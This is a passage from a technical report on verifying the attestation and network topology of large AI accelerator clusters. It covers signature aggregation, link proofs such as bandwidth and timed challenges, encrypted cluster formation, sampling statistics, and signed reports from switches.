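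NVIDIA could perhaps add BLS keys through a firmware update, since GPUs like the H100 derive their attestation keys when they start. The fused key would then certify the BLS key with an ordinary signature. It is unclear whether the security processor could run BLS at a reasonable speed, and NVIDIA hasn't announced any such plan. Without BLS keys, an operator can still send less data in three ways.

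The simplest method is a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every report, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. With the SHA-384 hash function, the root is 48 bytes. Once the operator has sent the root to the verifier, it can't change any report without changing the root. The verifier can then request any of the reports, and each comes with 15 hashes (720 bytes) that connect it to the root.

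The Merkle root doesn't show that the reports are valid, because the operator can build a tree from any data, so the verifier has to check a random sample of the reports. If 184 of the 18,432 reports were bad, a sample of about 450 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one, and would take up about 4.8 MB. If only one report were bad, the verifier would have to open 99 percent of them to have the same chance of finding it, so sampling would save very little. A Merkle tree is still useful for a public log, because it fixes the evidence at a certain date and lets the operator keep most of it private until someone asks for it.

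A succinct proof covers every report. It is a short piece of data which proves that a particular computation gave a particular result. Here the computation would check all 18,432 signatures and certificates, confirm that the keys are different, and compare the measurements with the approved values. The two best-known families are SNARKs and STARKs. Some versions also hide the inputs, so the verifier wouldn't have to learn which chips were in the cluster.

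The obstacle is the computing time needed to make the proof. In benchmarks of *leanVM*, leanEthereum's proof software for Ethereum, an Apple M4 Max processor handled 961 to 1,345 signatures per second and produced proofs of 126 to 338 KiB. The software can also merge several proofs into one. If it processed the example cluster's signatures in 27 groups and then merged the proofs four at a time, it would take roughly half a minute on one processor.

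However, those benchmarks use XMSS, a hash-based signature scheme, in a version leanEthereum chose to suit its proof system. ECDSA P-384 needs arithmetic with very large numbers and would probably be much slower. But the signatures don't have to be designed for the proof system. *Benchmarking SLH-DSA STARK Aggregation* (remix7531, 2026) used general-purpose software to combine checks of signatures from a standard hash-based scheme into one proof. An operator with 18,432 GPUs can also do far more proving than a blockchain validator can.

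An attested aggregator, which checks the reports inside a confidential virtual machine, would be much easier to build. It would send the verifier only a signed result and its own attestation report. Intel's attestation service already does something similar for up to eight GPUs at a time and returns an overall result along with the claims for each device.

Because the aggregator's key signs for the whole cluster, an operator who extracted it could forge the entire result, whereas extracting one GPU's key would only let them forge that GPU's reports. This is worrying when the operator has physical possession of the machine.

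| Method | Sent to the verifier | Works with ECDSA | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 184 MB | Yes | Size |
| BLS aggregate | 2.4 KB and the shared message | No | Needs new keys in the devices |
| Merkle tree with a sample of 450 | 4.8 MB | Yes | Misses small numbers of bad reports |
| Succinct proof | Probably hundreds of KB | In principle | Cost of proving P-384 signatures |
| Attested aggregator | About 10 KB | Yes | One stolen key can forge the whole result |

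An operator could also combine these methods. An attested aggregator could check every report, put them in a Merkle tree and sign the root. The verifier would then check a random sample of the reports against the root, so an operator who had stolen the aggregator's key would still risk getting caught. But for a single verifier with an ordinary internet connection, collecting all the reports is the safest option and needs no new cryptography.

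### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out ECDSA and BLS private keys from their public keys. The Ethereum Foundation's *Post-Quantum Ethereum* reports that most engineering roadmaps expect such a machine in the early to mid 2030s. Some of today's accelerators may still be running then, and nobody can replace a key that the manufacturer has burned into fuses.

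The need for aggregation makes it harder to switch to post-quantum signatures. According to *Quantum Disruption*, none of the three post-quantum signature schemes standardized by NIST, the US standards institute, can aggregate signatures as BLS does. The usual substitute is a succinct proof that all the signatures are valid. Ethereum's developers plan to replace BLS with hash-based signatures and use leanVM to produce the proofs. The Ethereum Foundation's team thinks the core upgrades could be complete by 2029.

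Early tests show that merging proofs takes a lot of computation. When a 2026 test network began doing it, a node run by the software company LambdaClass became so busy that it started missing its deadlines. LambdaClass's *ethlambda* describes how the company made aggregation about three times as fast and solved the problem. A cluster that attests once an hour would have much more time than a blockchain, which has to finish within seconds.

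Other researchers aggregate signatures from Falcon, a scheme based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). *Lattice-based signature aggregation*, by Nevado, Kim and Stopar, reports that a proof system called LaBRADOR needs about 74 KB for 10,000 Falcon signatures. Slow verification has been the main difficulty with lattice proofs. *Orthus*, by Bolboceanu, Bootle and colleagues (2026), cuts the verifier's time to a ninth when aggregating about 131,000 Falcon signatures.

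*Lemur* (Lin, Esgin and colleagues, 2026) presents a lattice-based multi-signature that merges signatures directly, without a separate proof. The Ethereum Foundation's *SNARK-Based Aggregation* is therefore too strong in saying that no known post-quantum scheme can do this. A combined signature for about a million devices is 380 KB, and verifying one for 1,024 devices takes 15 milliseconds. At the same rate per device, verifying the example cluster's combined signature would take about 0.27 seconds.

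Lemur can only merge signatures from the same time step, which suits attestation well because every round has its own nonce. But Lin and colleagues estimate that an earlier scheme, Chipmunk, offers only about 30 bits of security with its published settings, instead of the 112 bits its designers claimed, and a 30-bit scheme is easy to break. The field is still young, so it would be risky to build any of these designs into a chip before other researchers have had a few years to attack them.

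*QUASI* (Ioffe and Malkhi, 2026) has each member of a group authenticate only a few pieces of an agreed statement, which makes each contribution more than ten times smaller than a full hash-based signature. The method uses neither lattices nor succinct proofs. It assumes fewer than a third of the members are dishonest and needs contributions from only about two thirds of them. That is enough for a blockchain, where a large majority can confirm a block, but it is less useful for attestation, because a verifier wants evidence from every accelerator and can't assume that most of them are outside the operator's control.

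XMSS and Lemur also require each device to track which one-time keys it has used, since using one twice can allow forgeries. A GPU would therefore need a counter that survives restarts and that the operator can't turn back. With the settings in Lemur's benchmark, each device would have about a million keys, enough for two years at one round per minute.

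## Proving that two accelerators share a fast link

A verifier who has checked all 18,432 signatures from the example cluster still doesn't know which accelerators have fast links to each other. Many proposed agreements would need that information. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that five include limits on bandwidth or latency.

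Operators may also want to prove how their chips are linked, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives two examples. A user could avoid closer checks by showing that its devices form only small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside. A data center operator could show that none of the chips it bought for a site have gone elsewhere by proving that they are all networked together there.

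Proving that a fast link exists is much easier than proving that one doesn't, because an operator can always make a fast link look slow, but doing the reverse is hard.

### Why two valid reports are not enough

The attestation report that Gu and colleagues describe does not change when someone unplugs a cable. Two GPUs would produce equally valid reports whether they were in the same rack or in different countries. A fresh nonce would not help, because someone could forward it to a distant GPU to sign.

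Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* calls this a cuckoo attack. In Parno's example, malware on a user's computer forwards messages meant for the computer's security chip to a remote chip that the attacker holds. The remote chip is genuine, so its answers pass every check, and the user wrongly trusts the computer. Cutting the network connection doesn't reliably help, because an attacker who has extracted the remote chip's key can copy it to the user's computer. The user needs either trustworthy information about which chip is in the computer, such as a barcode from the manufacturer, or a hardwired connection to the chip.

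Current servers have the same weakness. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) and *TEE Anchor* (2026) both describe attacks that combine valid evidence from different machines.

Rezabek and colleagues' solution ties the CPU's evidence to a security chip that the cloud provider has certified, which shows that both are in the same chassis. It relies on the provider as a neutral third party with a reputation to protect, which is reasonable for a cloud customer but not for an inspector who suspects the provider. It also provides no evidence about a cable between two chassis.

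*PRA-TLS* (2026) distinguishes remote attestation from local attestation, in which two programs on the same platform check each other. A link proof falls between the two, because the devices have to check each other over the link and an outsider has to be able to check the result. The link then serves as Parno's hardwired connection.

A rack's GPUs connect through switch chips, so a "link" between two GPUs is a path through a switch chip, and the proofs below test the whole path. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a Blackwell-generation GB300 rack in which each pair of GPUs has 18 such paths, one through each switch chip.

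### A key exchange over the link

The simplest link proof has the two accelerators agree on a secret key through their NVLink ports. A standard method for this is a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which uses a public number g and keeps only remainders after division by a large prime:

1. The verifier sends the same nonce to accelerators A and B.
2. A picks a secret number a and sends g^a through its NVLink port. B picks a secret number b and sends back g^b.
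3. A raises the value it received to the power a, and B raises its value to the power b. Both get g^(ab), which an eavesdropper can't work out from g^a and g^b.
4. Each accelerator signs the nonce, both identities, both exchanged values and the number of the port it used.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and confirms that the two statements match.

If they match, the two named accelerators exchanged messages after the verifier chose the nonce. The port numbers are only as reliable as the firmware that recorded them, so the verifier also has to check both attestation reports. GPUs that encrypt their NVLink traffic must already agree on keys, but NVIDIA doesn't appear to publish a signed record of that agreement that outsiders could check.

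The exchange involves only a few hundred bytes, so it would also work over a slow connection. It can't detect a relay either. Stajano, Wong and Christianson note in *Multichannel protocols to prevent relay attacks* that encryption between two honest endpoints doesn't protect against relaying. A device in the middle can pass on every message unchanged without decrypting it, and both accelerators will still sign matching statements.

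The key is still useful for the next two proofs. If the accelerators use it to authenticate a timed or bandwidth challenge, the verifier knows the result applies to the same pair.

### A timed challenge

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, a paper from a 1993 conference, proposed detecting relays by measuring how long an answer takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick answer must come from nearby. Adapted to two accelerators, the method works like this:

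1. B picks a string of secret bits and sends A a commitment to them, which fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. A sends B one random bit. B immediately combines it with its next secret bit and returns the result.
3. A measures the round trip and repeats the exchange, say 64 times.
4. B reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange.
5. A checks the record, and the verifier gets the signed times.

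A distant device could answer in time only by guessing. It would have a 1 in 2 chance of guessing each bit correctly, and so a 1 in 2^64 chance of guessing all 64.

*Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) gives the formula for the largest possible distance:

d = c × (t_m − t_d) / 2

Here c is the speed of light, t_m is the measured round-trip time and t_d is the time the device takes to compute its answer. If the round trip takes 1,000 nanoseconds and the device takes 980 of them to compute, it is at most 3 meters away. But if the device actually takes only 880 nanoseconds, it could be 18 meters away, possibly several racks farther. The response time therefore has to be fixed in hardware that the operator can't speed up.

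Research on distance bounding distinguishes three kinds of cheating, which *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (2014) defines:

| Name | What happens | What it would mean in a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia fraud | Someone relays messages between honest devices | The operator forwards a challenge to a distant, unaltered chip |
| Distance fraud | A dishonest device pretends to be closer than it is | The operator has altered the distant chip |
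| Terrorist fraud | A dishonest device helps an accomplice answer for it | The operator has altered the distant chip and placed a helper nearby |

Measuring the round trip can counter the first two. Against the third, a verifier would depend mainly on firmware checks and protection against tampering.

Ordinary GPU software is far too slow and variable for measurements in nanoseconds. *Zero-SM NCCL* (2026) compared several ways of sending data between B200 GPUs. These are the delays for an 8-byte message:

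| Software | NVLink, same server | Network, two servers |
|---|---|---|
| NCCL send and receive | 9.7 µs | 31.4 µs |
| NCCL one-sided transfer | 16.7 µs | 15.9 µs |
| VCCL, low-overhead mode | About 25 µs | 13.0 µs |

Two of the three methods were slower over NVLink than over the network. A verifier who allowed 16.7 microseconds for an NVLink answer would also accept one that took 13 microseconds to arrive from another server. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) reports round trips of 16 to 24 microseconds between two H100s, a range that also overlaps the NVLink delays. The fastest and slowest NVLink results in the table differ by about 15 microseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 3 kilometers through fiber.

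Signing during the timed part would make this worse. Parno found that the security chips of the time needed half a second or more to produce a signature. Modern chips are faster, but *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) argues that their signing times still vary too much for a method that tolerates errors of only several nanoseconds. Brands and Chaum's design avoids this problem by leaving the signature until the end, but the single-bit answers still need special hardware. Hancke and Kuhn, in *An RFID distance bounding protocol*, say that measuring distances of meters or less with contactless tags also needs special hardware. Hancke (2010) adds that ordinary communication channels introduce delays that can hide an attack. An NVLink port would probably need a small dedicated circuit to answer challenges.

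Even a perfect distance measurement wouldn't show how fast a link is. Two GPUs in neighboring racks may be 2 meters apart and be connected only by the scale-out network.

A timed challenge is more useful for ruling out distant chips, and ordinary software is good enough for that. A chip in Atlanta couldn't answer a challenge from Microsoft's Wisconsin site in less than about 11 milliseconds. If the verifier allowed only 1 millisecond, the answering chip would have to be within about 100 kilometers by fiber. The answer would still need a signature or a shared key to identify the chip, because thousands of others might be within range.

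### A bandwidth challenge

To test a link's speed directly, a verifier can have one accelerator send the other so much data that only a fast link could carry it in time:

1. The verifier sends A a new nonce and starts a clock.
2. A combines the nonce with a secret of its own and uses the result to generate 45 GB of random-looking data, which it sends through the link.
3. B computes a running hash of the data as it arrives.
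4. B returns the final hash, and A compares it with its own.
5. Both accelerators sign the nonce, their identities, the amount of data, the hash and the time taken, and the verifier stops its clock when it receives their statements.

B can't generate the data itself because it doesn't know A's secret. The operator can't compress random data to save time, and A can't start before it receives the nonce.

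An H100's advertised NVLink speed of 900 GB/s counts both directions, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, so it can send at 450 GB/s. Dividing 45 GB by the speed gives the time:

| Connection | Speed in one direction | Time for 45 GB |
|---|---|---|
| H100, NVLink | 450 GB/s | 0.1 s |
| H100, scale-out network | 50 GB/s | 0.9 s |
| B200, NVLink (measured) | 773 GB/s | 0.06 s |
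| B200, one network card (measured) | 50 GB/s | 0.9 s |
| Rubin, NVLink | 1,800 GB/s | 0.025 s |
| Rubin, scale-out network | 200 GB/s | 0.225 s |

The B200 figures come from *Zero-SM NCCL*, whose best method reached 86 percent of NVLink's peak speed. The other figures are peak speeds, so a verifier would have to allow some extra time. For an H100, a limit of 0.2 seconds would allow plenty of extra time and still require at least 225 GB/s.

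The 0.8-second difference between the two H100 results is about 25,000 times the longest small-message delay in the earlier table. It is also much longer than a typical internet delay, so the verifier can time the test from its own office without trusting a clock in the operator's building. For Rubin the difference is only 0.2 seconds, but the verifier can increase it by sending more data. B doesn't have to store the data, so its memory doesn't limit the size of the test.

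An operator might try to pass the test by combining several slow connections. The B200 servers in *Zero-SM NCCL* each have eight network cards, which can together carry 400 GB/s in each direction. If one pair of H100s used eight such cards, transferring 45 GB would take only 0.11 seconds. Testing all the GPUs in a server at once counters this, because eight H100s can send 3,600 GB/s over NVLink, nine times what the cards can carry. The simultaneous test doesn't slow down genuine links, because the switches let every GPU communicate at full speed at the same time.

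A relay is less of a problem here than in the other proofs. A device that can forward 450 GB/s is part of a fast link, so the claim about speed is still true, although the link map would omit that device.

A genuine link may fail the test if it is busy, so the operator would have to pause other traffic and be allowed a second attempt. A failed test can't prove that a link is slow, because the operator may have slowed it on purpose. The bandwidth challenge is the best of the three proofs for showing that a fast link exists, ideally after a key exchange to confirm the accelerators' identities. Showing that no fast link exists requires hardware that controls where an accelerator's data can go.

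### Encrypted cluster formation

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding such hardware to accelerators. A "guarantee processor" would check whether the accelerator follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect both against tampering. In the strongest design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component called an interlock, which can encrypt it. The devices would form a cluster in seven steps:

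1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, using a unique ID for each device.
2. Each guarantee processor reads this declaration and lists the devices that its accelerator has to send data to.
3. It obtains those devices' public keys, in one of the two ways described below.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
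6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. They load the session key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

In the approval version of step 3, the guarantee processor requests permission from an outside governance system. The system returns an approval certificate and the public keys, and can set limits on bandwidth or time. A regulator could require this approval before any workload starts and would then have a record of every permitted connection.

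In the decentralized version, the guarantee processor looks up the keys in a local table, usually supplied by the manufacturer. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the manufacturing process publish its own table, so that others can check whether the tables agree. The cluster can then start without contacting anyone, which an operator would probably prefer. But outsiders don't automatically learn how the operator has configured the cluster, so a verifier would have to request a signed record from the guarantee processors.

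The approval version also uses less public-key cryptography, according to Petrie and Aarne. This could be important if every device in a very large cluster communicates directly with every other. In the example cluster, step 5 would then involve about 340 million encrypted copies of session keys. If each accelerator sent data only within its own rack, it would need 71 copies, for a total of about 1.3 million across the cluster.

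Neither version proves that a cable exists, because the session keys can reach their recipients by any route. The protocol does control which accelerators can read the data, since an accelerator without the right session key can't use what it receives. An interlock could also enforce a bandwidth limit. These controls could support a claim that two groups of accelerators have no fast link, provided that data can't bypass the encrypted ports.

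O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to use such controls. A "fixed set" lets chips connect only to others in the same preassembled group. An "adjustable cap" limits how many other chips each chip can communicate with, and a regulator can authorize a change to that limit. The fixed set gives a verifier a simpler link map but makes broken chips harder to replace.

### One session key per sender

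AI workloads often send the same data to many devices, so Petrie and Aarne give each sender a single session key instead of one for each pair of devices. A rack in the example cluster would need 72 keys instead of 2,556.

The weakness, which they acknowledge, is that every recipient holds the sender's key. An attacker who compromises one accelerator in a rack gets the keys of the other 71 and can read or forge their transmissions. As a partial solution, each sender could occasionally sign a hash of its earlier messages with its private key. Recipients would then discover a forgery, though possibly only after using the data, and the attacker could still read everything. Lost packets would also need careful handling, because they could make a genuine record look wrong.

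Network switches that perform calculations on the data they carry need to decrypt it first. Petrie and Aarne would therefore give those switches guarantee processors too, which adds to the number of devices an attacker could target.

### What the encryption would cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 percent of its computing power. They assume roughly 50 operations per byte for the AES-256 cipher and half as many again to authenticate the data, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit integer operations per second, so for NVLink:

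900 × 10^9 bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) = 3.4 percent

| Traffic to encrypt | Speed | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3.4% |
| The GPU's own memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11.4% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

The paper's PCIe calculation uses 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11 percent, but the stated result is 0.5 percent. That result fits the PCIe speed of 128 GB/s given elsewhere in the paper, so the 3,000 GB/s in the formula is probably the memory speed, copied by mistake.

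The estimate is meant to give only an order of magnitude. It counts arithmetic but not the time GPUs spend waiting for encrypted data. That waiting may be why B200 servers lost 10 to 13 percent of their training speed with confidential computing on. Dedicated encryption circuits would leave more of the GPU free for its normal work, but they take up space and use power.

Authenticating only a random part of the traffic could reduce overhead. O'Gara and colleagues also mention occasional random authentication challenges as a fallback for chips that lack encryption hardware, but expect them to be less secure.

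Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in interlock hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Replacing the network cards would be quicker, but the cards carry only scale-out traffic. In the example cluster, this would help control links between racks but not the NVLink connections inside them.

### How many links to check

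The example cluster has about 170 million pairs of accelerators. The link map should list 654,336 of these pairs as NVLink connections, or 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 in each rack. A verifier could check a random sample of the listed connections.

Suppose that a fraction f of the listed links are false. A randomly chosen link is genuine with probability 1 − f, so the probability that n checks find nothing wrong is (1 − f)^n. To find at least one false link with 95 percent probability, the verifier needs:

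(1 − f)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

For f = 0.01, this gives 298.07, so the verifier has to check 299 links.

| Share of false links | False links in the example cluster | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 65,400 | 29 |
| 1% | About 6,540 | 299 |
| 0.1% | About 650 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | About 65 | 29,956 |

The number of checks hardly depends on cluster size. A cluster ten times as large would also need 299 checks to find a 1 percent rate. The formula slightly overstates the number for large samples because a verifier wouldn't check the same link twice.

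The verifier has to choose the sample of links to test after the operator has committed to the link map, for example by sending the root of a Merkle tree. Otherwise the operator could make the map correct for only the chosen links. The choice also has to be unpredictable, or the operator could prepare only those links for the test.

Choosing pairs completely at random can be inefficient. If a single accelerator had no NVLink connection, 71 of the listed links would be false, and the verifier would need roughly 27,000 random checks to have a 95 percent chance of noticing. Pairing every accelerator with one other in its rack would be better, because it takes only 9,216 checks and the disconnected accelerator can't pass.

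Bandwidth challenges are quick enough to test every pair within a rack. The 72 accelerators can form 36 pairs at a time, so 71 rounds cover all 2,556 pairs. At Rubin's peak speed, 71 transfers of 45 GB would take 1.8 seconds, and all 256 racks could run the test at the same time. Each accelerator could sign one list of its 71 results, keeping the total to 18,432 signatures. Sampling is more useful for checks that need human work, such as an inspector tracing cables.

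### What sampling can't catch

If one of the 654,336 links is false, a verifier that makes 299 checks has a 0.05 percent chance of finding it. Missing a few false links may not matter when the claim is that most of the cluster is well connected, but even one link can be important to a claim that two clusters are separate.

A hidden fast link between racks wouldn't be on the operator's map, so a sample of listed links could never include it. The verifier could instead test some of the 169,205,760 pairs of accelerators in different racks, but the operator could slow down the hidden link during the test, and more checks wouldn't prevent that.

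The formula also assumes that each check gives the right answer. If a relay or an altered chip can defeat the link proof, all 299 checks may pass. A sample applies only to the time of the test, so the verifier would have to repeat it at unexpected times to detect later changes to the cables.

### Links that exist but aren't used

A link proof shows that two accelerators could exchange data quickly when the verifier tested them, but not that they exchanged any data during a training run.

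Most pairs of GPUs in a large cluster may never communicate directly. *Zero-SM NCCL* describes a hierarchical method in which each GPU uses the scale-out network only to exchange data with GPUs in the same position in other groups. NVLink then distributes the data within each group. If the example cluster worked this way, each GPU would have 255 direct partners in other racks, and 2.35 million pairs would use the scale-out network, or 1.4 percent of all pairs in different racks. With a ring, in which each GPU passes data to the next, only 18,432 pairs would use it.

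A verifier needs to know which links exist to judge what an operator could do on short notice, but needs records of actual traffic to reconstruct a particular training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that devices could log what they send to each other. An operator could then show, for example, that a model's weights had never left a certain group of chips. This requires the logs to cover every route out of each device, which no current product offers.

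### Latency certificates for rented GPUs

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) presents a test for customers who rent a GPU and can't get an attestation report from it. The test needs only ordinary software, and it measures the topology inside a single GPU, not the links between GPUs.

The test program runs on each of the GPU's processing units in turn and measures how long it takes to read from different parts of the GPU's memory. It puts a summary of the results and hashes of the program and data in a small certificate, which a verifier can check without a GPU.

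In the measurements, the 148 processing units on a B200 formed two equal groups. A B200 consists of two chips in one package, so reading memory took 278 clock cycles within a group and 308 across groups. An H200 also had two groups, while an older V100 had none. A customer who paid for a B200 could therefore notice if the provider had substituted a V100.

The exact pattern of delays may also identify an individual GPU. Over six hours at full load, the delays on an RTX 5090 typically varied by only 0.09 cycles. The test distinguished this GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but these are different models. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that two GPUs of the same model can be told apart.

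They also measured network delays to estimate where a GPU was. With 169 measuring points on the internet, they placed the B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and ruled out 11 false locations. For a V100 the uncertainty was 270 kilometers. They acknowledge that the method can't place a GPU in a particular rack.

The certificate is weaker evidence for a regulator than for a customer, because a customer runs the test program, while in an inspection the operator might run it, and the GPU doesn't sign the measurements. A similar program could perhaps time reads from another GPU's memory over NVLink, but Alpay and Alpay didn't try this, so their results don't cover links between accelerators.

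## Using switches and fabric managers as witnesses

A network switch can provide evidence about many links because it has information about the device at the other end of every cable plugged into it. Testing each pair of accelerators in different racks of the example cluster would require about 169 million checks, but fewer than 1,500 switches could carry all the traffic between those racks. If each switch signed a list of its neighbors, the verifier could work out how any two accelerators connect without testing that pair.

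Signed lists from switches could also help show that a link doesn't exist. An operator can slow down a hidden link during a bandwidth test, but the cable still takes up a port. The list would have to cover every port, including empty ones, so the operator couldn't leave one out.

### How many switches the example cluster needs

The fat-tree, a common layout for scale-out networks, has three layers of switches called edge, aggregation and core. Each edge switch uses half its ports for network cards and half for the aggregation layer. According to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026), k-port switches can connect k³/4 devices this way and offer every pair the same capacity.

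A Spectrum-6 switch chip has enough bandwidth for 64 ports at a Rubin GPU's full 1.6 Tbit/s. With 64-port switches, the example cluster would need 576 edge switches (18,432 / 32), 576 aggregation switches, and 288 core switches (18,432 / 64).

| Layer | Switches | Cables to the layer below |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 576 | 18,432 (to network cards) |
| Aggregation | 576 | 18,432 |
| Core | 288 | 18,432 |
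| Total | 1,440 | 55,296 |

Networks built from smaller switches need more of them. With 42 ports per switch, the formula gives 2,205 switches for up to 18,522 accelerators. NVIDIA's *Validated and Supported Cables and Switches* lists an InfiniBand switch with 36 ports, and three layers of those could connect at most 11,664 accelerators.

An edge switch's neighbor is a network card, not an accelerator. Each accelerator in the example cluster has its own card, but the verifier would still need evidence from the server about which card belongs to which accelerator.

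### What fabric managers record

A fabric manager is software that configures a network's switches and keeps a record of what is connected. On InfiniBand, a program called the subnet manager does this. Misguided Engineering's *Fabric Initialization* and NVIDIA's documentation describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. The subnet manager asks the nearest device for its type, its number of ports and its GUID, a 64-bit identifier.
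2. It sends the same request through that device to each of its neighbors, and repeats this until it has found every switch and network card.
3. It records which port connects to which, along with each link's width and speed.
4. It gives every device a local address and sets up the routes between them.
5. It sweeps the network again at regular intervals to look for changes. Debian's manual page for OpenSM, a widely used subnet manager, gives a default of ten seconds and notes that the administrator can turn sweeping off.

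The result is close to the link map that a verifier wants, but nobody signs it or the answers that OpenSM collects. OpenSM writes to an ordinary log file, which the operator can edit. Devices store their GUIDs in flash memory, and NVIDIA warns that an untrusted network card could return a false GUID or claim to be a switch. The subnet manager isolates devices with duplicate GUIDs, which catches a copied identifier but not an invented one. InfiniBand's "keys" work like passwords and aren't used in any cryptographic calculation.

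NVIDIA's remedy is a file that lists every expected link. The subnet manager can ignore or isolate any device that isn't in the file. This protects a cloud company from a tenant with a tampered card, but it doesn't help a regulator, because the operator writes the file. According to NVIDIA's *OpenSM Static Topology Configuration REST API*, the manager also omits unlisted links from its model, and the report of differences doesn't show new links. A verifier who uses the manager's records should therefore ask for a fresh discovery without the file and compare the result with evidence from the switches.

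NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) adds a map and an inventory of the network. NVIDIA's *Devices Window* shows each device's GUID, type, vendor and firmware version. UFM can also compare the current network with a "master topology" and report what has changed. By default, UFM uses the latest topology as the master when it starts, but the operator can replace it with a newer map or an uploaded file, according to NVIDIA's *Topology Compare Tab*. A report of no differences therefore means only that the network matches a map of the operator's choice.

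On the scale-up network, a program that NVIDIA calls Fabric Manager configures the NVLink switches. It also keeps an ordinary log.

Ethernet has no subnet manager. Switches and servers usually identify their neighbors through the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP), in which each device regularly announces its identity and port number on every cable, and the neighbor stores the announcement in a table. Announcements in standard LLDP are unsigned, so a device can announce a false identity.

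### What switches and network cards sign

Many switches and network cards can already sign reports about themselves. An InfiniBand switch has a TPM, the same kind of security chip as in an NVLink switch tray. NVIDIA's *TPM* document lists what the switch measures when it starts: its platform firmware, the bootloaders, the operating system kernel, and the certificates that determine which software may start. The TPM signs these measurements together with a nonce, which the verifier can supply.

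Network cards sign more detail. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* includes hashes of the card's firmware and configuration, version numbers, debugging status, and codes for the manufacturer and model. NVIDIA also supports such attestation on the older ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 cards and on BlueField-3, a data processing unit (DPU), or network card with its own processor and operating system.

None of these lists has an entry for the device at the other end of a cable or for a link's speed. The ConnectX-9 list has no entry for the card's GUID either, so a verifier can't directly match a signed report to a device in the subnet manager's records.

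| Source | What it records | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Subnet manager | All devices, ports and links in an InfiniBand network | Nobody |
| UFM | The same, with firmware versions and changes | Nobody |
| NVIDIA's Fabric Manager | GPUs and switches on NVLink | Nobody |
| LLDP table | The neighbor on each Ethernet port | Nobody |
| InfiniBand switch's TPM | Boot firmware, kernel and startup policy | Security chip |
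| Network card or DPU | Firmware, configuration and model | Key held in the device |

Links therefore appear only in unsigned records, not in the signed reports on the scale-out network. Hopper's lists of switch identifiers come closest to combining signatures with link coverage, but only within one server.

A switch could probably sign its port table with its existing hardware. A TPM contains registers that software can add hashes to but can't set to a chosen value. The switch could hash its port table, add the hash to an unused register, and have the TPM sign that register along with the startup measurements and the verifier's nonce. NVIDIA's *TPM Commands* describes a command that lets the user choose which registers the TPM signs.

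However, NVIDIA's documented measurements stop at the kernel. The program that reads the ports starts later, so an operator with administrator rights might be able to replace it or add the hash of a false table to the register. To prevent this, the switch would have to measure that program too and stop the administrator from writing to the register. The switch chip's firmware might be a better source for the table, since it is harder to alter than ordinary software.

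### Joining local views into one map

Management software would be the easiest source of evidence if the operator were cooperative. But O'Gara and colleagues warned that tampering is easy, which is a good reason not to rely on a fabric manager's records in an inspection.

Their other concern, that a switch or card has information only about its direct neighbors, is less serious, because a verifier can combine the local views:

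1. The verifier sends the same nonce to every switch and network card.
2. Each device returns a signed list of its ports, with the identity and port number of each neighbor and the speed of the link.
3. The verifier checks the signatures and rejects any report with the wrong nonce.
4. It accepts a link only if the devices at both ends list each other, with matching ports and speeds.
5. It flags every other entry, and every device that appears as a neighbor but hasn't sent a report.

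Suppose a very small network has two switches, A and B, and two network cards, C and D. Each switch has three ports and each card has one. Leaving out speeds, the four signed reports are:

| Report from | Port 1 | Port 2 | Port 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch A | Card C, port 1 | Switch B, port 1 | Empty |
| Switch B | Switch A, port 2 | Card D, port 1 | Empty |
| Card C | Switch A, port 1 | | |
| Card D | Switch A, port 3 | | |

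The verifier can accept the links between A and C and between A and B, because both ends of each link report the same connection. But B reports that card D is on its port 2, while D reports that it is connected to port 3 of switch A, which A lists as empty. Card D has only one port, so at least one of the reports is wrong or out of date.

Two reports contradict card D's, but a majority doesn't settle the matter, since the operator may have altered both switches. A technician might also have moved the cable while the verifier was collecting the reports, so the verifier should first ask again with a new nonce. If the reports still conflict, the operator can turn off port 2 on switch B, which should disconnect card D if B's report is right. An inspector who doesn't trust that result needs to trace only one cable.

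Temporary contradictions would be common in a large cluster. *D-Pingmesh* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,463 brief link failures in a production network over 30 days, with 96.4 percent of the links recovering within 30 seconds. The paper also cites a daily failure rate of 0.005 percent for cables in Google's TPUv4 machines. At that rate, about three of the example cluster's 55,296 cables would fail every day.

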